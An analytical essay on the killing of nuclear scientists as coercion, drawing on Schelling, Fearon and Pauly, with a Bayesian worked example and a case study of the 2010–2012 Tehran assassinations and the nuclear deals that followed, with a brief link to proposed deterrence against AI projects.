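# Attacks on scientists as a signal of unlimited aims, from Iran's nuclear program to AI researchers

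## What a choice of target can reveal about an attacker's aims

The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, who are writing a book on the practice, use the term "scientist targeting" for capturing, threatening, injuring or killing scientists to hold back another state's weapons program. During the Second World War, Allied and Soviet forces raced to capture German scientists, both to keep the bomb from Hitler and to use the captives' expertise in their own nuclear programs. Jordan and Whitlark's June 2025 article, *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, counts nearly 100 instances from 1944 through 2025. At least four countries were responsible. The United States and Israel allegedly carried out the most, and Britain and the Soviet Union carried out others. The targeted scientists worked in nine national programs, and since 1950 they have most often worked for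 Egypt, Iran or Iraq. Ten people involved in Iran's program died in attacks between 2007 and early June 2025. Israel then killed at least 14 more during its war with Iran and openly claimed responsibility.

A government whose scientists are being killed has to work out what the attacker wants. Granting a concession may end the attacks if the attacker wants one, but if the attacker wants the government gone, a concession only weakens the victim before the next attack. According to one argument, a state that kills the experts when it could have wrecked the machines wants the capability gone for good, so no bargain will satisfy it. The same reasoning could apply to an attack on AI researchers, which could happen under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for unilateral AI dominance. The argument is hasty in inferring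 a motive from a method, and it conflates wanting to eliminate a capability with wanting to eliminate a government.

### Limited aims, unlimited aims and permanent denial

An attacker has limited aims if it would stop once the target accepted a specific constraint. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the United States imposed a naval blockade on Cuba and threatened worse to get the Soviet missiles removed. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, observes that there was no doubt about what Washington demanded or whether Moscow could do it, and that both sides could see roughly how to check that the missiles had gone.

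An attacker has unlimited aims if it would keep attacking, whatever the target conceded, until the target's government or its power to resist was gone. American policy towards Saddam Hussein's Iraq in 2002 and 2003 comes close to this. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that Washington undercut its own threats by refusing to promise that Saddam could stay in power if he gave up the forbidden weapons. On that reading, nothing Iraq could have handed over would have stopped the invasion.

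Permanent denial is the narrower aim of ensuring that the target never has one particular capability, and a state can pursue it without having unlimited aims. Libya in 2003 is an example. The United States and Britain insisted that Muammar Qaddafi abandon his nuclear program altogether. According to Pauly (2025) in *The Art of Coercion*, a study of four nuclear disputes, they then worked hard to convince him that he would not be the next Saddam and could survive without it. He conceded and kept power for another eight years, until American and British airpower helped to topple him in 2011. So the two governments wanted denial and were willing to live with the regime, at least for a time.

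A state bent on permanent denial may therefore have limited aims in the strict sense, since its target can meet the demand by giving up the capability. But Schelling noted that when compliance means sustained good behavior, the coercer needs a pledge, a hostage, or a threat it can resume. A state that must never build a bomb is never finished complying, so its adversary always has a reason to keep the means of attack ready, which can feel to the target much like facing an enemy who will never stop.

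An attacker that wants to destroy a government will usually also want to deny it nuclear weapons. Evidence that an attacker wants to deny a government those weapons permanently is therefore not enough to show whether it also wants to destroy that government.

### Threats and assurances

Coercion works by giving the target a choice, so it depends on an assurance, which is a stated or implied promise that attacks will stop if the target complies. A target that expects to be attacked either way gains nothing by complying. Schelling's example is a man with a gun, whose threat "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it carries the unspoken addition, "And if you stop I won't."

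A state can reassure its target more easily when it is trying to prevent something than when it is trying to force a change. A guard who has not fired all day has already shown that he will hold his fire if no one advances. Schelling used the word compellence for a threat meant to force a change, in which the coercer starts doing something painful and promises to stop when the target acts. The target cannot test that promise beforehand. If the coercer promises to hold its fire once the target moves back a mile, the target may still fear being forced back a second mile. Schelling therefore held that the coercer must be able to stop or reverse a compellent action when the enemy complies.

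Schelling also thought that the design of an action could show the limits of the demand behind it, a property he called connectedness. If the Soviet Union harassed aircraft in the Berlin air corridor, airlines could infer that the quarrel was about Berlin. If it harassed the same airlines over the North Pole and said this was because of Berlin, they would have less reason to think the harassment would end when the Berlin flights did. By that standard, killing only weapons scientists is better connected to a weapons program than striking a power station, and it might even show that the program is the only issue in dispute. But Schelling also ranked compellent actions by what makes them stop. The best stop automatically when the target complies. The worst are those that only the initiator can stop, and can stop at any time, whether or not the target complies. Assassination campaigns belong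 in this last group, because shutting down the centrifuges doesn't automatically stop the killing of physicists, and the target has to take the attacker's word that it will end.

Reid Pauly argues that strong states are bad at making believable promises, partly because they are strong. American threats have succeeded between 18 and 31 percent of the time, depending on the count. Pauly attributes much of this low success rate to what he calls the assurance dilemma: the steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the accompanying promise less so. A state that masses bombers shows that it can strike, but also makes it easier to strike after the other side gives in. When a reporter asked a senior official in the Bush administration what lesson Iran should draw from the invasion of Iraq, the official answered, "Take a number." Iran had good reason to believe this threat but could not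 learn from it how to avoid an attack.

Pauly gives several reasons, all relevant to the killing of scientists, why even a sincere coercer may end up punishing a target that complied. The coercer may have other grievances tied to the same punishment. In August 2023, for example, Washington agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in exchange for five detained Americans. After Hamas attacked Israel that October, Washington pressed Qatar, which held the money, to freeze it again before Iran had spent any. A second state with larger demands, which Pauly calls a spoiler, may also continue the punishment alone, and Israel could play that part in any bargain between Tehran and Washington. Finally, the coercer may learn something from the concession, such as how far the weapons work had gone, that leads it to make new demands.

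Saddam's Iraq faced most of this during the 1990s. It destroyed its weapons programs and admitted inspectors but never fully confessed, and its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions. Cebul and colleagues quote the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, telling UN inspectors that "we do not have any guarantee that you will not attack us again," whether Iraq complied or not.

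The same three scholars tested the idea on the American public. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 people to advise the government in an imagined crisis of 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. Some respondents read that China was militarily superior in the region, and others that the United States was. Some read that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had later demanded more. On scales from 0 to 4, Chinese superiority raised belief in China's threat by about 0.4 and lowered belief in its promise of restraint by about 0.2. A record of restraint raised belief in the promise by about 0.34, did not weaken belief in the threat, and made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist. A government whose scientists are being killed may reason differently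 from members of the public considering a dispute over islands. Still, the experiment separates an adversary's strength from how it behaved the last time someone gave in, which usually appear together in historical cases.

*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, a formal model by Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus, finds a more limited role for assurances. In the model, threats are useful almost everywhere because they can extract a better deal, while assurances are necessary only where war would result without them. Assurances still matter when one state is already killing another's scientists, because the target is deciding under attack and its choice depends mostly on what it expects to happen after a concession.

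### Bargains that neither side can enforce

Even if the target learns that the attacker's aims are limited, the two may still fail to reach a deal. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), which became a standard account of why wars happen. War destroys things, so there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon gave two reasons why rational leaders might not reach one. The first is that they have private information and incentives to lie about it. The second, the commitment problem, can prevent a deal even when the target knows the attacker's aims, because one side cannot be trusted to keep the deal once circumstances change.

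He gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. They cannot rely on a peace agreement, because there is no sheriff to enforce it and neither can bind himself not to shoot. Repeated dealings do not help, because trusting the other wrongly even once would get a man killed.

Two states, A and B, divide something worth 1, and A gets the share *x*. Let *p_f* be A's chance of winning if it attacks first, *p_s* its chance if it strikes second, and *c_A* and *c_B* the damage a war would do to each side. A can expect *p_f* − *c_A* from attacking, so it will respect the division only if *x* is larger than that. B will respect it only if *x* is smaller than *p_s* + *c_B*. A division that both will keep therefore exists only if *p_f* − *p_s*, the advantage of going first, is smaller than *c_A* + *c_B*, the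 combined damage of the war. If A's chances are 0.7 and 0.4 and the damage to each side is 0.1, A needs a share above 0.6 and B will respect the division only if A's share is below 0.5. No division satisfies both, even though many would leave both better off than a war would.

Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often rule out peace. He thought they usually shrink the room for a bargain and so make other disputes more dangerous. He gave more weight to preventive war, which arises from shifts in power over time. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight early. Nuclear programs fit this pattern closely. A threshold state, one without nuclear weapons that could build one quickly, can promise to stay where it is, but its future governments may break that promise. Its adversary cannot bind itself either, because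 once the threshold state has dismantled its program, the adversary is relatively stronger and nothing holds it to the terms.

Pauly distinguishes the usual commitment problem from the problem of assurance. In the usual commitment problem, the target worries that conceding today will hurt it later by changing the balance of power or its reputation. When assurance fails, the target expects to suffer at once, whether it concedes or not. A third party that guarantees a settlement may help with the long-run worry, but a target that expects another assassination next month wants to know whether the attacker can call it off.

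### A worked example

How a killing should change a government's mind about an attacker's aims depends on a comparison that is easy to leave out. The numbers below are illustrative and don't describe any real state.

A government faces attacks on its weapons program and does not know whether the attacker's aims are limited or unlimited. Conceding what the attacker asks would mean giving up something the government values at 3 units, and an end to the attacks would be worth 10. If the attacker's aims are limited, the attacks stop after the concession and the government gains 7 on net. If they are unlimited, the attacks continue and the government loses 3. Refusing leaves matters as they are and counts as zero. If the government assigns probability *q* to unlimited aims, the expected value of conceding is 10(1 − *q*) − 3, which is above zero only when *q* is below 0.7.

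Suppose the government initially puts the probability that the attacker's aims are unlimited at 0.4. Conceding is worth 3 on average, so it would concede. Then the attacker kills a scientist, which attackers with unlimited aims do with probability 0.6 and attackers with limited aims do with probability 0.1. The probability that the attacker is unlimited and kills is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the probability that it is limited and kills is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. By Bayes' rule, the government's estimate rises to 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8, and it refuses. If limited attackers instead killed scientists with probability 0.4, the second figure would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, the estimate would rise only to 0.5, and the government would still concede.

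| Rate at which limited attackers kill scientists | Estimate of unlimited aims after a killing | Expected value of conceding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | −1 | Refuse |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 | Concede |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 | Concede |

In the last row, both kinds of attacker kill equally often, so a killing is no evidence of the attacker's aims, however shocking it is. With these starting figures, a single killing changes the decision only if unlimited attackers kill more than three and a half times as often as limited ones. Every case therefore requires an estimate of how often attackers with limited aims do the same thing.

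A demand for permanent denial changes a different part of the calculation by increasing the loss from conceding. If renouncing a capability forever means a loss of 6, compared with 3 for a temporary limit, then conceding makes sense only while *q* is below 0.4. A government that puts *q* at 0.5 will refuse, although the attacker might have kept its word. An observer could easily conclude that the government had inferred unlimited aims from the killing, when it refused because the terms were too harsh.

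Repeated killings are weaker evidence of unlimited aims than they first appear. If limited attackers kill at a rate of 0.4 and each killing counts as independent evidence, the estimated probability of unlimited aims is 0.5 after one death, 0.6 after two and 0.69 after three, and passes the threshold only with the fourth. In reality the later deaths are not independent, because an attacker that has found that its campaign works is likely to continue for a while whatever its ultimate aim. Each further killing therefore adds less evidence than the one before.

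People may not reason like this. Cebul and colleagues discuss the work of Max Abrahms, who studied why terrorists so seldom get what they demand. He attributes it to people confusing the extremity of a group's methods with the extremity of its goals, so that bloodier attacks make the group's threat more believable but its promise to stop less believable. In the example, they assume the first row of the table applies without asking whether the second does. A government can make the same mistake about another government. If it does, the attacker loses its bargain even though the inference was wrong, and pointing out the error will not restore it.

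### What sets people apart from buildings

Killing scientists can be a form of coercion even though, unlike sanctions or a freeze on funds, it cannot be reversed. Schelling required only that the coercer be able to stop or reverse its action, and an attacker can stop killing and so can offer to spare the survivors. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, distinguishes brute force, which succeeds when a state uses it, from the power to hurt, which is most successful when a state holds it in reserve. A killing is brute force to the extent that it removes a skill from the program, and coercion to the extent that the survivors and their government expect more killings. These two uses conflict, because an attacker that has killed nearly everyone it meant to kill has few people left to spare.

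An irreversible attack also makes it harder for the target to give in. Schelling remarked that the bombing of North Vietnam itself changed the meaning of any step Hanoi might take to comply, because such a step would now look like submission. Jordan and Whitlark expect a similar effect after assassinations, because the public may treat the victims as martyrs and rally to a government that then redoubles its nuclear effort. In the worked example, this would make conceding worse for the target, in addition to any change in the estimate of the attacker's aims.

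Attackers may also target scientists for what they know. Some of that knowledge is tacit, meaning skill gained by practice that documents do not fully capture. The best-known argument about tacit knowledge in this field is in Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The weapons designers they interviewed described a craft that depended on judgment and on learning from experienced colleagues. They also noted how much work later nuclear powers had to do for themselves, even when they began with information from an earlier program. MacKenzie and Spinardi reasoned that if the last people with the skill retired without training anyone, the world would in an important though qualified sense have uninvented the bomb, because a later generation would have to relearn a good deal to build it again. They were writing about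 skills lost through lack of practice, but their reasoning also explains why an attacker might think people a better target than a building, which a state can rebuild from its drawings.

Some parts of a nuclear program depend more on a few individuals than others do. Producing fissile material takes large plants and many trained staff, so no small group is indispensable. Weaponization, which means turning that material into a working, deliverable device, may depend on a much smaller group, whose leaders also know how to run such a project. After the deaths of June 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security judged in *Significance of the targeted nuclear scientists in the 12 day war* that Iran had lost its most capable and experienced weapons personnel, along with scarce management experience. An Iranian official replied that hundreds of nuclear scientists could replace the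 dead. Both statements may be true, because a state can train successors, but they will be slower than the people they replace.

Because successors can learn, killing scientists does not permanently deny a capability unless the attacker keeps doing it, generation after generation. A single round of killings only delays it. An attacker who wanted permanent denial and had no other instrument would need an endless campaign, which its targets would find hard to distinguish from unlimited aims. To judge the attacker's aims, observers need to know whether it keeps killing after the target has accepted its demand and whether it goes after students and replacements, which a single death, even of a famous scientist, cannot show.

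### Rival purposes of a killing

States kill scientists for several reasons, most of which are open to attackers with either limited or unlimited aims. The obvious reason is delay. Even a government with very modest final aims may want a few years for sanctions to work, for talks to progress or for the other side's leadership to change. William Tobey, a former American nonproliferation official, thought the method could achieve little more than delay. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Tobey (2012) called its advantages modest at best, since it might slow a program but not halt it, with some deniability for the attacker. He saw assassination plots as products of desperation, which arise when a state perceives an existential threat and sees no military or diplomatic way to meet it. Such desperation shows how much the attacker fears the weapon, but not that the attacker would reject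 a reliable way of getting rid of it. Israel's killing of scientists in June 2025 does not fit his picture of a state with no military options, because it accompanied air strikes on nuclear facilities.

An attacker may also care less about the victim than about everyone who hears of the attack. In 1980 Israel's intelligence service allegedly bombed an Italian engineer's home and his firm as a warning to Europeans working on Iraq's nuclear project. Jordan and Whitlark, whose data cover threats and injuries as well as deaths, report that proponents of targeting scientists argue it may warn others of the perils of supporting proliferation. Such intimidation coerces individuals. It gives an engineer a clear choice and a credible assurance that he will be safe if he leaves the project, even when the government that employs him has received no such offer.

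A state may punish another for something it has already done, or to influence other audiences. Pauly recounts how Henry Kissinger, during the crisis of 1975 over the American ship *Mayaguez*, urged air strikes on Cambodia even after it had released the crew, as an example to anyone else who might take hostages. A state could likewise kill a scientist to avenge a past wrong or to impress a third country. No concession by the target state would have averted such an attack, yet the attacker may have no further aims against that state.

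An attacker may also kill scientists to disrupt a negotiation. If it fears a bad deal between its enemy and its ally, it can try to make the talks politically impossible. It wants the victim's government to conclude from the killing that it faces enemies with unlimited aims. A government that suspects this motive has reason to discount the killing as evidence about the other negotiating party, though it must still ask whether that party could restrain the attacker.

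The historical record does not yet show how common each of these purposes is. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data, calls the idea of targeting scientists old but seemingly rare. According to the Notre Dame International Security Center, Whitlark identified 48 killings in a talk there on her work with Jordan. She said the number is hard to interpret, because 48 is not many if the method works and a great many if it does not. Estimating the rates in the worked example would also require data on the occasions when states with limited or unlimited aims could have killed scientists but held back, which a list of attacks leaves out. Many attributions rest on allegation, and with about four attackers in eighty years, a large share of the nearly 100 instances come from a few governments repeatedly making the same decision.

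Jordan and Whitlark doubt that killing scientists does much against proliferation. Removing individuals may delay a program, they write, but is unlikely to destroy one, and it could increase a country's desire for nuclear weapons. Iran may have thousands more scientists. If attackers share that doubt, a killing is weak evidence that they want to deny the weapons permanently, because they would not expect it to achieve that. If they are more confident, it is stronger evidence. Israel's military described the attacks of June 2025 as a significant blow to Iran's ability to acquire weapons of mass destruction. That statement describes the damage done, and a government that wanted only a few years' delay could have made it too.

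## The killings in Tehran from 2010 to 2012 and the nuclear deal that followed

Iran is a direct test of the claim that killing scientists rules out a bargain, because it made a nuclear deal after such killings. Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four men with real or alleged links to Iran's nuclear program and wounded a fifth. Iran reached an interim nuclear agreement with the United States and five other powers in November 2013 and a full one in July 2015.

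### The attacks and a disputed death

Lists of the dead often begin with Ardeshir Hosseinpour, though he may not belong on them. Hosseinpour, a physicist at the uranium conversion plant in Isfahan, died in January 2007, reportedly of gas poisoning. Stratfor, a private American intelligence firm, reported that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had killed him. According to Good Morning America's *Killing Iran's Nuclear Scientists*, the Iranian government replied that he had died in an accident and had no part in nuclear research. In 2014 his sister blamed Iran's own Revolutionary Guards, saying they had killed him for refusing to do weapons work. Tobey thought an industrial accident was possible. Nobody has settled how he died, which is one reason counts of the dead for these years vary between four and five.

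The first clear killing came on 12 January 2010, when Masoud Ali-Mohammadi was killed by a bomb outside his home. He was a professor at Tehran University who specialized in quantum field theory and particle physics. According to the United States Institute of Peace's *Timeline* of alleged Israeli attacks, the government described him as a nuclear scientist, though not one employed by the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, which runs the country's enrichment plants.

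On the morning of 29 November 2010, two bombings killed Majid Shahriari and wounded Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani. Shahriari taught nuclear engineering. His publications, which Physics World reviewed, pointed to medical uses of nuclear physics and a particular interest in how neutrons travel through matter, which is relevant to both reactors and weapons. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of the Atomic Energy Organization, said Shahriari had worked on one of the country's biggest nuclear projects but would not say which. Abbasi-Davani had clearer military ties. Discover's *Iran's Nuclear Program* described him as a defense ministry scientist and a member of the Revolutionary Guards, and the UN Security Council had put him on a sanctions list in 2007. He recovered, became head of the Atomic Energy Organization, and died in Israel's attack of June 2025.

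Gunmen killed Darioush Rezaeinejad on 23 July 2011. State media first identified him as a physics professor with a similar name, then as an electronics student. A deputy interior minister denied that he had any nuclear role. A foreign official and a former UN inspector alleged that he worked on high-voltage switches, which set off the explosives in a nuclear warhead. Tobey writes that the head of Iran's nuclear program later confirmed a connection. The last attack, on 11 January 2012, killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, a 32-year-old chemical engineering graduate, and his driver. Iran identified Ahmadi Roshan as a supervisor at Natanz, its main enrichment plant.

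FDD (2025), a report from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, lists five scientists whom Israel killed between 2007 and 2012. It places all of them in the Amad Plan, Iran's organized weapons effort until 2003, or in the activities that followed it. Public descriptions of Rezaeinejad fit that claim best. Ahmadi Roshan worked on enrichment, and Ali-Mohammadi's field was some distance from bomb design. If the victims were all weapons specialists, the campaign was closely connected, in Schelling's sense, to a demand that Iran not build a bomb. If they included a theorist and a plant supervisor, Tehran had some reason to think the attacker objected to all Iranian nuclear work.

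### Accusations, denials and false confessions

Iran blamed Israel and the United States for every killing, and sometimes Britain as well. After the last killing, the White House and the State Department issued an unusually strong condemnation. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, "categorically" denied any American involvement in violence inside Iran, according to a New York Times report that Daily Alert (2012) summarized.

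Tobey writes that all three accused countries, including Israel, denied involvement in the killings, but other accounts say Israel neither confirmed nor denied it. Haaretz's *Western intelligence sources tell Time Magazine Israel's Mossad targeted Iranian scientist* (2012) reported that the sources told Time in January 2012 that the Mossad was responsible, and that a senior Israeli official said he "doesn't feel bad" about the dead man. The Forward's *Mossad Tries To Avoid Entangling Iran Jews* cites sources who said Israelis had carried out the killings themselves, without hiring Iranian dissidents. These reports rely on unnamed sources, but the sources agree with one another, and hardly any outside analyst has proposed a more likely culprit.

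The evidence Iran offered was much worse. In May 2012 it executed Majid Jamali Fashi for killing Ali-Mohammadi. Western intelligence officials reportedly accepted his confession, but the BBC Persian journalist Jiyar Gol pointed out in *Iran tortured me into confessing to be an Israeli spy* that the Israeli passport state television displayed as his appears to be an altered image from Wikipedia. Amnesty International recorded that in August 2012 a state television documentary, "Terror Club", showed twelve people confessing to a part in the killings.

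One of them was Mazyar Ebrahimi, who ran a company that equipped television studios. He told Gol that intelligence ministry interrogators beat the soles of his feet with electric cable for about forty days before he agreed to confess. His brother gave Human Rights Watch receipts that he said placed Ebrahimi in Iraqi Kurdistan on the day he had supposedly led the team that killed Ahmadi Roshan. The ministry then wanted him to also take the blame for a 2011 explosion at a Revolutionary Guards missile plant. The Guards, who ran a rival intelligence service, sent an officer to question him, and the officer found his story inconsistent.

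In March 2013 Tehran's prosecutor announced charges against 18 people. According to IranWire, a news site that Iranian journalists run from abroad, none of them stood trial and the authorities had quietly released them all by August 2014, though Gol dates Ebrahimi's release to 2015. A second prisoner, Nader Nouri Kohan, told IranWire's Shahed Alavi (2019) in *Exclusive Interview* that interrogators had tortured him for five months to make him play the Mossad officer in charge. According to IranWire, the ministry did this because it could not find the killers and needed to look competent.

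Iran may still have been right about who ordered the killings. But its leaders' certainty did not come from the men they put on television, and their public accusations are weak evidence of what their intelligence services had found out.

### Enrichment before and after

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, regularly reported how many centrifuges Iran had installed. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010) gives a count made 17 days after Ali-Mohammadi's death. A second report, IAEA (2010), covers the weeks before the November bombings. A third, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2013), appeared ten days before the interim deal.

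| Date | Centrifuges installed at the main Natanz plant | Cascades in operation there | Low-enriched uranium gas produced since 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | 8,610 | 23 | 2,065 kg |
| October to November 2010 | 8,426 | 29 | 3,135 kg |
| November 2013 | 16,428 | 52 | 10,357 kg |

Iran also filled a second plant in these years, Fordow, near the city of Qom. Fordow had no centrifuges in February 2010 and 2,710 in November 2013. By then, Iran still had 7,154 kg of its low-enriched uranium in gas form. It had also made 410 kg enriched to nearly 20 percent, which is much closer to weapons grade, and about 196 kg of this remained as gas.

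Judging by the IAEA's totals, average output at Natanz also rose, from about 120 kg of low-enriched gas a month between November 2009 and October 2010 to nearly 200 kg a month over the following three years. There was no visible dip around the bombings of November 2010, with 29 cascades running three weeks before them and 31 in February 2011, according to IAEA (2011).

These figures do not show whether the killings sped up or slowed Iran's program. Iran had told the agency about Fordow in September 2009, before the first of the four deaths, and workers were already preparing more of the Natanz halls in January 2010, so the growth may not have been a response to the killings. The program might also have grown faster without them. The table measures only enrichment, and Ahmadi Roshan was the only victim who worked on it. Iran went on adding centrifuges after he died. If Rezaeinejad was working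 on warhead switches, his death would have slowed weaponization, which inspectors at an enrichment plant could not observe.

Sabotage also makes the effect of the killings harder to measure. Stuxnet, a computer virus that Israel and the United States allegedly developed, made centrifuges at Natanz spin too fast and break. USIP cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that the virus destroyed at least 1,000 of about 9,000 centrifuges. Meir Dagan, who left the Mossad in January 2011, told Israeli reporters that the damage to the program meant Iran could not build a weapon before 2015. That was four years later than the last public Israeli estimate, Time reported. His forecast combined every kind of damage, so we cannot tell from it how much of the delay came from the killings.

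Outside analysts expected little from the killings. Tobey, writing before the last attack, reasoned that a weapons program employs hundreds of key people and that any country able to run one could survive losing several. He also doubted that an attacker could pick the right victims, because it would have to predict whose skills the program would need next. Once a program matures, its engineers and technicians may matter more than its famous physicists. The killings would also make the program more secretive, so the attacker would know less about its progress.

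The campaign was also meant to frighten Iranians away from nuclear work, as CBS News and The Forward both reported from their Israeli sources. It is hard to establish whether this worked, because a student who quietly chooses another field leaves no record and Tehran had no reason to publish the numbers. A commentary on the Belfer Center's *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes. Left Unspoken on Iran?* page argues that covert action as a whole set the program back briefly but repeatedly, and convinced the Iranian elite that outsiders had penetrated their secrets. On that account, the attacks were part of the pressure that brought Iran to the negotiating table. The argument is plausible, but Iran was under pressure from sanctions and the threat of an Israeli air strike at the same time.

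### How Iran's leaders interpreted the killings

After Ahmadi Roshan's death, Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, accused the CIA and the Mossad of planning or supporting the murder. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, called this the regime's strongest accusation yet. But Khamenei also described the killing as a sign of weakness. *Iran supreme leader says U.S., Israel spy agencies behind killing* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) quotes him as saying it showed that "the global arrogance," his term for the United States and its allies, had "reached a deadlock" against Iran. He added that the nuclear program "does not depend on any one person." The Revolutionary Guards similarly said that threats and terror would not stop the nation's path and that martyrdom would strengthen it, according to Critical Threats, an American research project.

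Other officials gave more specific motives. Mohammad Esmail Kosari, a member of parliament's national security commission, said that the West and Israel wanted to halt Iran's advance in nuclear science. Another official thought Western services hoped to provoke a security clampdown that would keep people away from the March elections. Both remarks appear in Radio Zamaneh's *Iranian Scientific Elite Sacrificed at the Altar of Nuclear Policies*, which also notes earlier attempts to pin the killings on domestic opponents.

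Kosari was in effect alleging an attempt to deny Iran a whole science permanently. That is a broader aim than Washington or Israel admitted to, but not an unlimited one. These men were speaking to mourners and voters, though, and a leader who privately feared for the regime would probably not have said so at a funeral. Iran's conduct is better evidence. The day after Ahmadi Roshan died, it declared itself ready for "serious" nuclear talks with the powers, according to the Agence France-Presse reports in Space War's *Furious Iran wants action over scientists killing* (2012).

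Iran's response was limited, at least in public. In 2011 its ambassador to the IAEA, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, called the killings a crime against humanity but said that Iran was "not going to retaliate." But in January 2012 Khamenei promised to punish both the killers and those behind them. A month later, bombers targeted Israeli embassy staff in India and Georgia. Israel blamed Iran, which denied involvement. Many observers saw the attacks as revenge for the scientists, though Iran's other quarrels with Israel could also explain them.

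Iran also put the wounded Abbasi-Davani in charge of the agency whose staff were under attack. In September 2011 he used that post to accuse the IAEA of helping to expose the victims. Tobey predicted that such grievances would make Iran less willing to let inspectors meet its scientists, and the next two years fit his prediction. Between January 2012 and May 2013 Iran and the IAEA held ten rounds of talks on unresolved questions, including access to personnel, without concrete results. When they signed a framework for cooperation in November 2013, all six of its first steps concerned sites, reactors and enrichment technology rather than people.

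### Evidence for a halt in 2013

Many accounts say that Israel ended the campaign in 2013 because the Obama administration demanded it. This claim rests largely on a March 2014 CBS News article, *U.S. pushing Israel to stop assassinating Iranian nuclear scientists*, by Dan Raviv, who co-wrote a history of Israeli intelligence. His sources, unnamed people close to the Israeli services, told him they had felt pressure from Washington, "more than a hint," to stop killing people inside Iran. Raviv gave a second reason, that Mossad officials had concluded the work had become too dangerous and did not want their best operatives captured and hanged. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had since told the agency to concentrate on finding evidence that Iran was cheating on the interim deal.

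Raviv did not say when the killings stopped. His headline put the American pressure in the present tense, more than three months after the interim deal, so it is uncertain even whether the pressure came before the deal. Within a day, JTA's *Israel stopped assassinating Iranian scientists at U.S. urging* (2014) had changed the report of pressure to stop into a report that Israel had stopped, and its headline gave Washington's urging as the cause.

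Earlier reporting suggests that the campaign had already slowed. In March 2012, two months after Ahmadi Roshan's death, Israeli security officials told Time that the Mossad had cut its operations in Iran, including assassinations, by "dozens of percent." One of them attributed the reluctance to Netanyahu, who worried that an operation might go wrong, according to Ynet's *Mossad cuts back on Iran operations*. Solar Daily noted that Benny Gantz, the head of Israel's armed forces, said around the same time that he was "escalating" special operations. This does not contradict the officials' account, because Gantz commanded the army, not the Mossad, and was speaking about operations all over the world.

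USIP's list has no killing of a nuclear scientist between January 2012 and November 2020, so the killings paused 22 months before the interim deal. American pressure is a plausible reason. *Restraining an Ally* (2018), a study of the American and Israeli governments in 2011 and 2012, describes how the United States increased pressure on Iran while restraining Israel, which kept hinting that it might bomb Iranian nuclear sites alone. But the study concerns air strikes, and a government can work hard to prevent a war while saying little about covert killings. On this evidence, the killings paused for several reasons, including the danger to Israeli agents, and American pressure may have helped keep them from resuming.

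The pause is therefore weak evidence of limited aims. Israel stopped while Iran was still adding centrifuges, not in response to a concession. An attacker with unlimited aims might also have paused to protect its agents. Tehran could see that the killings had stopped but could not know why or for how long.

### Making a deal with an accused government

In the interim agreement of 24 November 2013, Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5 percent and to dilute or convert its stock of gas enriched above that level, in return for limited relief from sanctions. The agreement took effect on 20 January 2014. By that February, according to IAEA (2014), Iran had stopped enriching above 5 percent and its stock of the more highly enriched gas had fallen to about 161 kg. In the full agreement of July 2015, Iran accepted much stricter limits, including a cut of about two-thirds in its installed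 centrifuges and a 300 kg cap on its stock of low-enriched uranium. Most of the limits would expire after ten to fifteen years.

The killings do not explain this change well. Hassan Rouhani became president in August 2013, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *UN Nuclear Watchdog* (2013) observed that Iran had almost stopped expanding enrichment in his first three months, adding only four centrifuges at the main Natanz plant. This slowdown came before there was a deal. The nuclear talks had gone badly over the previous year and a half, although there were no killings in that time. The end of the killings was therefore not enough to produce an agreement, and the change of government and the cost of sanctions probably mattered more.

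Iran may have been able to make this bargain only because it was negotiating with a different state from the one that had killed its scientists. The United States had condemned the last killing, and Israel did not take part in the talks. More important, the United States controlled what Iran most wanted, which was relief from sanctions. In the earlier worked example, the only reward for conceding was an end to the attacks. If sanctions relief is worth 5 units to Iran and the concession means giving up 3, Iran gains 2 by conceding even if the killings are certain to continue. Iran could therefore benefit from the deal even if it believed that Israel's aims were unlimited, provided that the concession did not leave it more exposed to Israel.

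But Khamenei had accused the CIA by name less than two years earlier, and Iranian officials had also blamed Britain, another of the six powers. He may not have believed his own accusation, in which case he had learned little about American aims from the killings. Or he may have believed it and thought the terms worth having anyway, which would mean that a government may strike a bargain even with those it thinks killed its scientists. Either way, Iran's leaders did not conclude from the killings that a deal with the United States was useless.

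The deal's terms also helped, because Iran gave up much of its enrichment only for a limited period and kept the right to do the rest. A demand that it abandon enrichment forever might have failed even if no one had killed any scientists. The small number of killings and the secrecy around them probably mattered as well. Four scientists died in two years and no government claimed responsibility, which left Khamenei free to call the killings a failure and to decide how strongly to respond.

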